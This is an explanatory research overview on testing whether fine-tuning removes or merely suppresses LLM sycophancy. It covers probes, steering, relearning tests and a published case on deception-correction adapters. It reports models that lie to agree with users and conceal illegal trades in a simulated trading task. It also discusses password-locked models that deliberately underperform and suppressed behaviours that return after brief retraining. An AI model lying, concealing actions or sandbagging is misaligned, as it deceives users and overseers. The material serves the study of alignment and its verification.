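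Probes for a model's inclinations, such as refusal, may transfer less well than probes for truth. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in both, and the base model's direction still worked after post-training. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained model. If a probe trained before fine-tuning fails but one trained afterwards works, the representation has most likely moved. If the new probe fails too, that layer no longer contains the information in linear form, though another layer might.

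For an inclination probe, the four results lead to different predictions.

| Result | Reading on trained prompts | Reading on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Like that of a model that never had the behaviour, at every layer | The same |
| Stored exceptions | Changed | As before training |
| Suppression | Unchanged in early layers, shifted in late ones | The same |
| Conditional suppression | As for suppression, but the old reading may return with the cue | The same |

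The prediction for stored exceptions can fail. A constant vector can store arbitrary answers, so the probe readings might also move on prompts where the model still agrees. The memorisation control shows whether this happens at the rank and dataset size that the developer used.

The early and late pattern isn't dependable either. In synthetic tasks, fine-tuning has added "wrappers" around existing abilities in late layers, and the shift in the two 32-billion-parameter models described below is also in late layers. But preference training can spread small changes over many layers, as the toxicity experiment below shows. An unchanged early layer is also weak evidence that the behaviour remains if the probe there detects only the user's mistake, because the mistake would still be detectable after the behaviour was removed.

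The size of the internal change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell's blog post on unpublished work, describes 12 short LoRA runs. In a 70-billion-parameter model, advertising copy changed the internal features most and the next-word predictions least, while instruction data did the opposite. The post covers only four datasets at that model size, so the result is an example of a mismatch rather than evidence of a general rule.

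### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. If the activations at one layer have 4,096 entries, a linear probe on them can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples. High accuracy on the probe's training set is therefore little evidence that the model still represents the behaviour.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this directly. Their probes predicted parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No linguistic rule could produce these labels, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. They defined

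selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving it a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network did about as well as the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising.

The developer assigns random labels to source questions instead of words, tossing a coin for each of the 280 training questions and giving all its wordings the same label. They then train the control probe on four wordings of each question and test it on the fifth. Suppose a linear inclination probe scores 93% on the fifth wordings and a linear control probe scores 71%, a selectivity of 22 points. If a neural network scored 94% on inclination and 90% on the control task, its selectivity would be 4 points,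 and the linear probe would be the better choice despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Both figures have to come from the same questions. On new questions, the control probe would score about 50% however much it had memorised, because their labels would be new coin tosses. A selectivity of 22 points shows how easily this kind of probe could have memorised its labels, not that memorisation produced the other 71 points. The real probe's accuracy on new questions shows whether it learned more than the memorised labels.

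A control with random labels may miss a more specific shortcut. If the original model agreed with most medical mistakes and few geographical ones, an inclination probe could succeed just by detecting that the subject is medicine. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a similar shortcut, the position of a step in a chain of reasoning, by shuffling the real labels among the steps at each position. The developer can shuffle labels within each subject in the same way, so that a control probe can learn how often the model agreed in each subject but not on which questions.

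*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks have a weakness too, because random labels don't ensure that only the probe has learned the task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels for words, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. A model's activations contain a lot of information about which word or question it is processing, and a probe can use this to look up a random label.

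Another useful baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. On prompts that put alarming words in harmless requests, Tsatsos's probes had an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best such classifier. On a second set of prompts, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the classifier's fell to 0.640. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. A sycophancy probe could similarly react to phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" rather than to the mistake.

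### Steering and deletion

Even a selective probe may read information that the model never uses. To test this, the developer can change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and deletion takes it out:

steering: h → h + c·m·u

deletion: h → h − (h·u)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. If deleting the direction from the original model doesn't make it agree less with mistaken users, the direction probably matters little for the behaviour, even if the probe's AUC is high.

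The choice of question after steering also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change a correct "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place. The developer could similarly ask the steered model whether the user's claim is true. A direction that changes this answer affects what the model treats as true as well as its willingness to agree.

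In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply this approach to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model writes one set of replies under instructions to show the trait and another under instructions to avoid it, and a second model scores them. The researchers discard replies that are incoherent or don't follow the instructions, then take the difference in average activations between the two sets, as Grant and colleagues did for their trait direction.

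Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted such vectors for sycophancy and three other traits throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. They could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Later training, mostly the preference-training stage, reduced but did not eliminate the sycophancy vector's effect.

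Steering a model into a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour survived fine-tuning. If almost any fluent model contains a direction for sycophancy, steering can probably make even an honest model sycophantic. The developer should therefore compare how strongly each model must be steered. If the fine-tuned model starts agreeing at c = 0.1 and the model that never had the behaviour needs c = 0.4, that would suggest fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour rather than removing it. Nobody has established how large this difference has to be.

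### Toxicity after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and influential example of suppression, using toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model that continues text. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction affected the output.

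The probe also helped identify particular neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector, which it adds to the activations. Some value vectors closely matched the toxicity direction and made insults more likely.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors were almost unchanged. Small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons became less active. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458. A tester could have trained a good toxicity probe both before and after DPO, but only the intervention showed that the model could still easily produce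 the behaviour.

Later work found that this explanation covers only a small part of the effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the activity of toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to post-DPO levels, which produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The seven-neuron result still shows that the toxicity was recoverable, but it does not identify everything that training changed.

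### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad medical advice or to keep a word secret. The paper compared each model with its original by running 10,000 ordinary texts through both and averaging the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

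These averages revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated into words such as "culinary", and adding them to the activations made the model mention baking when asked for a joke about a physicist. An automated investigator with this information and five test prompts identified the training's general purpose in 91% of the models. Without the information, it did so in 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

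Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting in which the model, because every training example shares a subject, can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, but only along the direction of the average difference between the two. In three models trained on false facts, this raised the loss on the training data. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of the three, which suggests that the constant change in activations had been harmful there.

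The developer's thousand rewrites also share a subject, so an adapter trained only on them could make the model slightly more inclined to contradict people everywhere. This fault is different from storing a thousand separate exceptions, but in probe results it can look like a general correction. Running the probe on prompts about recipes and travel gives a baseline. If the inclination to agree falls as much there as on prompts with mistaken users, the adapter may just have made the model more contrary.

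Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject, but the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one of the three tested. A developer who mixes ordinary conversations with the rewrites should therefore check that sycophancy on held-out prompts falls as much as it did without them.

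The replacement test may also help detect suppression. The developer can calculate the average difference between the two models' activations on prompts with mistaken users, restore the original model's activations along that direction, and see whether the fine-tuned model agrees with mistaken users again on new questions. If it does, much of the old mechanism is probably intact. The control directions should be differences between the model's own activations at random pairs of tokens, as in Minder and colleagues' test, because replacing activations along a completely random direction usually has almost no effect.

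## Testing how easily the behaviour comes back

Probes and activation swaps can find a trace of the old behaviour only at the layer and along the direction that the developer chose, but a relearning test doesn't require choosing either. The developer briefly trains the corrected model on examples of the old behaviour and records how soon it returns. If the behaviour is gone, relearning it should take as long as teaching it to a model that never had it.

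### Measuring the saving

The comparison gives a single number:

saving = 1 − (examples the corrected model needs) / (examples a never-taught model needs)

Suppose the corrected model agrees with half of all mistaken users after retraining on 10 sycophantic replies, and a model that never had the habit needs 40 to reach the same rate. The saving is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. If fine-tuning removed the habit, the saving should be near 0. A saving near 1 means the corrected model had almost nothing left to learn.

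The amount of training a corrected model needs to relearn a behaviour means little unless it is compared with the amount needed by a model that never learned it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a small language model's knowledge of biology. After treatment with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the activations on unwanted text, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology to return to its original level. Models trained on data without biology needed 85 or 92 million, depending on how much the filter left out. The RMU model therefore needed about 85% fewer tokens.

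*UNO* (2025) reports single runs in which image generators were briefly retrained on 20 examples of something they had unlearned. They picked up less of it than a model that had never seen it when the images were handwritten digits, but more when the images were celebrity faces.

The removal reference described earlier supplies a never-taught model. The developer should merge the correcting adapter into the weights and give both models a fresh adapter of the same rank, so that both have the same number of weights to train. Training a copy of the never-taught model on the rewrites first would also help, because otherwise the extra training could explain a difference between the models. Frequent tests matter too, because if the developer tests only after 10, 20 and 40 examples, the true counts in the example above could be anything up to 10 and anything from 20 to 40, so the saving could be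 anything above 0.5.

### The wrapper account

The idea that fine-tuning hides old abilities with a small change but leaves them in place comes largely from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small transformers whose abilities they knew. They compiled some from a written program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

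In the main task, a model first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" for a small change like this on top of an old ability.

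Models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning showed evidence of wrappers. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and accuracy on the b's fell. In most conditions, a linear probe could also recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers about as well as in the original model. The compiled models still attended to the a's unless the learning rate was higher and the data lacked the shortcut.

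Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count a's. For comparison, they took a model that had originally learned to count b's and fine-tuned it on a's.

| Model | Training steps to count a's again | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| b common in the original training | 100 to 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| b rare in the original training | 3,000 | 0.33 |
| Comparison model | 4,500 | – |

The reductions in steps are approximate, because the first row gives the number of steps until the model did well, while the other rows give the number until it was perfect. The paper's summary describes the revival as taking only a few gradient steps, which is true only relative to the comparison.

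A second experiment is closer to the developer's problem because it concerns a tendency. Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Most of these models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so the behaviour had not been removed. The most successful method reduced this to 12%, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, they appeared in 56% of the corrected model's stories and 31% of the other model's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the other model had caught up.

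The percentages fluctuate widely (one model went from 88% to 50% and then to 75%), so small differences mean little. The counting results also depend on a low learning rate and, in part, on a shortcut that the researchers planted. Together, the experiments show that fine-tuning can easily produce suppression, but not that it always does.

### Retraining on some prompts and testing the others

In a variant that tests more directly for stored exceptions, the developer retrains the corrected model on sycophantic replies to 140 of the 280 training questions, then tests it on the other 140. If the model stored each correction separately, retraining on the Sydney question should undo that correction and leave the one about boiling water intact. If fine-tuning instead suppressed a habit of sycophancy, the habit should return on all the questions at once.

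Training on sycophantic replies about geography could also teach an honest model to agree with users about medicine. If sycophancy returns on topics outside the retraining data, this is therefore evidence of suppression only if it increases more than it does in the never-taught model after the same retraining.

| Result | Other 140 trained questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Agrees about as often as the never-taught model | The same |
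| Stored exceptions | Mostly still corrects the user | Agrees, as it did before the retraining |
| Suppression | Agrees much more often than the never-taught model | The same |

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) kept retraining from teaching the model the facts it would be tested on by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied three unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter model, retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the other facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts as a group rather than removed them.

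The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, and guessing would give about 25% on four-option questions. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% at best after the same retraining. This supports the earlier caution that a method that works on the removal reference may not work on the developer's own model.

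Deeb and Roger also tried to build a model that hid facts individually. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. This setup is close to a list of stored exceptions. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

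The inference in the middle row of the table can therefore be wrong. A plausible explanation is that the model learned one way of hiding an answer and a list of names that triggered it, and retraining disabled the hiding for every name. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts that a model hides in separate places, such as different layers. If retraining undoes corrections one at a time, that is good evidence that they are stored separately, but they may still be stored separately if it undoes them all together.

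Answers to new questions before any retraining help to settle such cases, because a model with stored exceptions already agrees on those questions. The developer can also run the test on the memorisation control by retraining it on half of its rewritten questions. If the control's corrections on the other half also disappear, the behaviour returning on both halves in the main adapter is not evidence against stored exceptions.

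### Models with abilities known to be hidden

Another way to check the test is to hide an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then trained the models on correct answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

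Training on one category of mathematics problem also restored the ability to solve the others. Training on one subject often restored ability in another, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked the two with different passwords. This is more evidence that behaviours tied to separate cues can return together.

In a small artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden by accident may be less prominent in the model, and so harder to bring out, than abilities that researchers strengthened before locking them.

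In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) added the never-taught model that this design lacks. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then made suppressed versions by training only the upper layers to forget the cities of 48 people, so the lower layers still held the answers. Ordinary questions barely distinguished these versions from a model that had never learned those cities, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.58. Retraining on half of the 48 people and measuring the gain on the other half gave an AUC of 0.65 to 0.80. Partial retraining can therefore detect suppression that ordinary questions miss, though not reliably for a single fact.

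Kaleem then tested real unlearning methods and reports that probes and relearning gave opposite results. The conflict is clear for RMU, where probes gave an AUC of 0.50 to 0.54 and relearning gave 0.82. It is less convincing for NPO, a method that penalises the old answers. On the larger model, both tests gave an AUC of roughly 0.6 or below, and the conflict appears mainly on a rescaled measure that Kaleem describes as unstable. He also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so the test's normal variation is unknown.

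Probabilities can also show signs of suppression without a relearning test. Every model that Kaleem had made forget gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did, which suggests suppression because a model that never learned a fact has no reason to avoid it. The developer can likewise compare the probability of a sycophantic reply in the corrected and never-taught models. A very low probability in the corrected model would also make the relearning test harder to interpret, because that model might need as many examples as the never-taught one despite relearning faster. Rewriting doesn't directly penalise the old reply, so the gap may be smaller than in Kaleem's models.

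### Further training on harmless data

The developer can also continue training on data unrelated to agreeing or correcting, such as recipes or programming exercises, as customers may do with a finished model. If the model becomes sycophantic again, it is less likely to have learned this from the new data, which should contain no examples of sycophancy. The never-taught model still needs the same training, in case the data contains flattery that nobody noticed.

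*Erase or Hide?* (2025) used several methods to make a 3-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of facts. Retraining on 10% or 30% of those facts recovered much of the rest, and harmless training recovered forgotten facts in most of the unlearned models. In the password experiments, by contrast, training on subjects that had never been locked did little to restore the locked ones.

Corrections can also fade without the old answer returning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) overwrote 1,000 facts in Llama 2 and then trained an adapter on commonsense reasoning. The share of successful edits fell from 93% to 50% with one editing method, but only from 51% to 47% with another. A failed edit could mean that the model gave the old answer or a third one. For sycophancy, the developer should therefore count replies that agree with the user separately from replies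 that only fail to correct them.

### Whether a quick return proves anything

A quick return may show only that language models learn fast, so it should be compared with how quickly the never-taught model learns, which can be the same size and train on the same examples. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs.

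All three models now behaved almost identically. When Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two at every learning rate tried. The English-only model and the one that had started from random weights learned it at about the same speed. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. General learning speed can't explain the difference, so something in the old weights must have survived the training meant to remove Korean.

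A harder objection to answer is that some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that usable directions for sycophancy appear very early in pretraining, so even an honest model might need only a dozen examples to become sycophantic. If the corrected model needs ten, the saving is 0.17, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. In such cases, a small saving would be weak evidence of removal. The developer should report both counts, and can lower the learning rate for both models to make any difference easier to detect.

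A large saving also doesn't show what survived. Kaleem suggests that a model's weights may remain close to the old solution even when a probe no longer detects anything in its activations. Such a model arguably no longer has the behaviour, only weights close to ones that would produce it. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model, because the behaviour would return just as quickly either way.

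### Making removal last

Lee and colleagues based a method on their result. They first suppress the behaviour in the usual way, then train a new model with random weights to imitate the suppressed one. The new model learns to act like the old one but apparently doesn't acquire its remaining ability to produce the behaviour. In the language and arithmetic tasks, the new models relearned the behaviour much more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

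Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by imitation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random weights

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the random weights. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning achieved by retraining on filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from which the researchers tried to remove dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Relearning slowed, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data for the repair.

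Shilov and colleagues instead prepared for removal during the original training, so their method can't be used on a model that already exists. They allowed text labelled as biology to change only a reserved set of weights, and later set those weights to zero. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the model trained with the strictest filter.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested unlearning on existing models, with sycophancy as one of five targets. They argue that standard unlearning methods are easily reversed because they change the same directions in the weights that relearning changes. In one model, the 50 most prominent directions accounted for 33% to 41% of the measured change from standard methods and 34% of the change from relearning. Their method shrinks the update along such directions, which reduced the share of unlearning's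 change that fell there to about 6%.

After relearning, the remaining fall in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times larger with Sondej and colleagues' method than with the best standard method. The standard methods had looked equally good at suppressing a tendency to condone animal abuse, but relearning completely reversed their effect. These results show that the new method resists relearning better. They don't show that it removes the behaviour, because the study had no never-taught model for comparison. Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning runs suppressed more at first but held up less well after relearning. The developer could test for this by measuring the saving for adapters kept after one pass and after several.

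An adapter trained on rewrites leaves the original weights in place and is much like the bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to behave as if it had never seen Korean. If the saving is large, more rewrites of the same kind may not reduce it. Training a fresh or partly randomised model to imitate the corrected one is more promising, but nobody tried it on sycophancy in these experiments, and the developer would have to measure the saving again afterwards.

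## All the tests applied to one published case

Even a large saving can be misleading if the never-taught model was a poor match, and each of the other tests has gaps too, so the developer has to look for a pattern across several tests. The table shows the pattern each of the four results should produce in a model trained to stop agreeing with mistaken users.

| Test | Removal | Stored exceptions | Suppression | Conditional suppression |
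|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the trained format | Corrects the user | Agrees | Corrects the user | Corrects the user |
| New wordings, formats and longer conversations | Corrects the user | Agrees | Corrects the user | Corrects the user, unless the prompt contains a cue |
| Cues from the data that taught the behaviour | Corrects the user | Agrees | Corrects the user | Agrees |
| Higher adapter rank | New prompts stay corrected | Only trained prompts improve | New prompts stay corrected | New prompts stay corrected without the cue |
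| Leaving an example out of training (behaviour score) | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Near 0 without the cue |
| Shared part of the adapter alone, on new prompts | Often keeps the correction | No correction to keep | Often keeps the correction | Often keeps it without the cue |
| Probe for the inclination to agree, on new prompts | Like a model that never had the behaviour | As before training | Often unchanged in early layers, shifted in late ones | The same, but the old reading may return with the cue |
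| Retraining on a few old replies | Saving near 0 | Nothing to restore on new prompts | Large saving | Probably a large saving |
| Further training on harmless data | Stays corrected | Still agrees on new prompts | May agree again | May agree again |

Removal and suppression differ only in the last three rows. The rows on rank, the shared part and probes are less reliable than the others because each had exceptions in earlier experiments.

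Tang and Khanna ran enough of these tests on the same kind of adapter to make their study a useful case.

### How Tang and Khanna trained the models

The experiments used QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("R1" below), which both write out their reasoning before they answer. In most training prompts, a system prompt made agreeing with the user the assistant's main objective, and the user then suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. One user asked which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942 and suggested Sydney. R1 answered Darwin when it got only the question, but with the system prompt and the user's suggestion added, it told the user that Sydney was correct. The other prompts came from MASK, a benchmark that often gives the model a role with a reason to lie, such as a drug company's spokesperson.

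Tang and Khanna kept a prompt only if the model answered truthfully without pressure and falsely with it. Of 7,268 sycophancy prompts, 17.6% passed this check for R1 and 36.5% for QwQ. Together with the MASK prompts, these made 1,359 examples for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ. They held back 15% of the examples for testing. They paired each pressured prompt with the reasoning and reply that the same model had given to the neutral version.

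They then trained a rank-16 adapter for 500 steps with one example per step, so training used only the first 500 examples, once each. Because many examples shared a question, these 500 covered 243 different questions for QwQ and 271 for R1, close to the 280 in the developer's plan. To keep this repetition out of the test, Tang and Khanna dropped every test question that also appeared in training and used one prompt per question, which left 286 questions for QwQ and 120 for R1.

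They sampled three replies to each test prompt. A program flagged the prompt if any final answer asserted the false claim, and the language model Claude then judged the flagged replies, or a sample of them where there were many. By this measure the original models gave false answers on 66.6% (QwQ) and 50.4% (R1) of the test prompts, although all of them had drawn a false answer before. Chance explains some of the shortfall from 100%, and the program also missed some false answers. When Claude checked 60 prompts that the program had not flagged for the original models, it found false answers on 25, so the true starting rates were higher.

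### New questions and new kinds of pressure

After training on the plain neutral replies, deception on the held-out questions fell to 0.7% for QwQ and 2.5% for R1. The next table adds the tests with other kinds of pressure.

| Test | QwQ, before and after | R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions, trained instruction | 66.6% → 0.7% | 50.4% → 2.5% |
| Same kind of question, no system prompt | 8.8% → 0.0% | 16.9% → 3.9% |
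| Three reworded instructions | 32–75% → about 3% | 62–73% → 7–8% |
| New trigger in the user's message | 23% → 10% | 65% → 10% |
| Three turns of pressure | 76.6% → 3.0% | 53.8% → 10.2% |
| New MASK prompts with a role that favours lying | 44% → 21% | 35% → 18% |

The rows for reworded instructions and the new trigger count every flagged prompt, so they include some false alarms.

Tang and Khanna's results are hard to explain as stored exceptions. The held-out ratio must be at least 0.99 for QwQ and 0.95 for R1, whatever the rate on the trained prompts, because a proportional fall can't exceed 1. The adapter also had little opportunity to memorise, since each question appeared only about twice. In another run, Tang and Khanna trained QwQ on 90 MASK examples and no sycophancy examples. Deception on the held-out questions, nearly all of which test sycophancy, still fell from 66.6% to 7.4%.

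The models also gave the right answers instead of merely avoiding the wrong ones. QwQ's accuracy under pressure rose from 2.4% to 75.9%, about the same as its 74.8% without pressure. Accuracy needs to be checked separately because NPO, the method that penalises old answers, cut QwQ's deception to 2.5% but brought its accuracy under pressure to only 22.4%. In 20 of 25 flagged replies that Claude judged, the model had kept the flattery and dropped only the false claim.

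The correction was weaker in situations less like the training examples. Lying in a role fell only by about half, even though MASK prompts made up 13% to 18% of the training examples. In a simulated trading task, the models made fewer illegal trades but were no less likely to conceal the ones they made.

Conditional suppression is harder to exclude, because Tang and Khanna chose the new triggers by hand and did not search earlier training data for cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that even the position of a cue can matter. They trained two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". One of their four methods used neutral targets like Tang and Khanna's. Every training hint came before the question. When the hint came at the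 end of the prompt, this method removed only 14% of Gemma's errors by a strict count, and Llama followed wrong hints more often than before training. Placing the training hints at four different positions made the correction work for hints at the end too, but in Llama it halved the effect on hints at the front.

Tang and Khanna's models may show less of this. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when the training replies came from the model itself or included reasoning, and Tang and Khanna's training replies meet both conditions. But Dubiński and colleagues taught their models to misbehave under a prompt that excused it, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

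### Retraining on false replies

Tang and Khanna then trained the corrected models on a few false replies and tested them on other questions. These figures are flag rates on 273 questions for QwQ and 103 for R1.

| Further training | QwQ | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 false replies to prompts used in the correction | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 10 false replies to unseen questions | 78.8% | 80.6% |
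| 25 false replies to prompts used in the correction | 85.7% | 56.3% |
| 100 honest replies to related neutral questions | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Original model, for comparison | 71.1% | 63.1% |

Ten steps brought most of the behaviour back, and it returned on questions outside the retraining data. For QwQ, only three of the ten replies to prompts from the correction were sycophantic, because the other seven came from MASK. The 100 honest replies had almost no effect, but they are a mild test, since honest answers could reinforce the correction. Recipes or programming exercises would have been more neutral.

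To distinguish relearning from ordinary learning, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same ten replies and looked at the questions those models had previously resisted. QwQ then gave in on 44% of them and R1 on 31%. This comparison is limited because the original models were already sycophantic on most questions, so they can't stand in for models that never learned the behaviour, and because the questions they had resisted may be ones where sycophancy is unusually hard to induce.

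The corrected models also continued training the adapter that held the correction, whereas the original models had no adapter and must have started with a new one. When Tang and Khanna merged QwQ's correction into its weights and attached a fresh adapter, ten replies raised the flag rate to only 2.2% and 3.3% in two runs, while twenty-five raised it to 88.3%. The behaviour still came back quickly, but the ten-step figure depends on the retraining setup, and nobody can calculate a saving from these results.

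Neither more capacity nor more training made the correction last. After ten false replies, QwQ's flag rate was 82.4% with a rank-64 adapter and 72.9% with a rank-16 adapter trained on the full set of 2,366 examples, compared with 65.2% for the standard adapter. Simulating the retraining during the correction kept the rate at 4.0% after ten replies, which would have looked like removal if testing had stopped there, but the rate reached 85.7% after 25.

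He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, found a similar weakness with behaviour they had installed. They taught two models to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 prompts with hints and correctly reasoned replies. Averaged over three seeds, the share of correct answers that a hint could overturn fell from 70.3% to 5.9% in one model and from 71.9% to 3.9% in the other. They report that such fine-tuning often suppresses behaviour only shallowly. Their own method, which also trains the model to recover from the start of a bad reply, lasted longer in most settings. On the smaller model, however, ordinary fine-tuning on the hint prompts held up better against large amounts of retraining.

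Suppression is the most likely of the four results for Tang and Khanna's models, because they did well on new questions and the behaviour returned quickly and broadly. The main doubt is that their system prompt openly asks for agreement, so even a model that was never taught the behaviour might learn to comply within 25 examples.

### What the probes add

Tang and Khanna recorded activations at the last token of each held-out prompt, at every eighth layer. A linear probe could still separate pressured from neutral prompts with 93% to 99% accuracy after the correction, compared with 99% before. The models therefore still detected the trigger, as an honest model would. The two kinds of prompt also differ so obviously in wording that they are easy for a probe to separate.

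The direction from neutral to pressured prompts changed little at layer 8, where its cosine similarity to the original was 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in R1. At layer 56, the average position of pressured prompts along the original direction moved from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. Tang and Khanna call this a late-layer counter-shift and suggest that a few training steps can cancel it, which would explain the quick return.

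This matches the first table's pattern for suppression, but they did not reverse the shift to see whether the deception came back. They also tried to predict from the activations which questions the original model would give in on. The AUC was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1, too low to show whether an inclination to deceive had survived.

Gupta and colleagues supply some of the missing causal evidence for their smaller models. After training, they reset a few attention heads known to carry hints to the answer, using the heads' activations without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%, so the old mechanism was still in use. The correction learned in training varied in location, though. In Gemma trained with neutral targets, it was mainly in layers before these heads, so a late shift is not a dependable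 sign of suppression.

### A correction that spreads too far

With the plain neutral targets, the correction also spread too far, which is the opposite of storing exceptions. Tang and Khanna gave the models 30 prompts whose system prompt asked them to keep a secret, such as a surprise party. QwQ originally kept 27 of the secrets and R1 28, but after the correction each kept only 2. QwQ's compliance with ordinary system-prompt instructions, such as avoiding commas, fell from 94.2% to 74.8%, and R1's from 82.4% to 54.8%.

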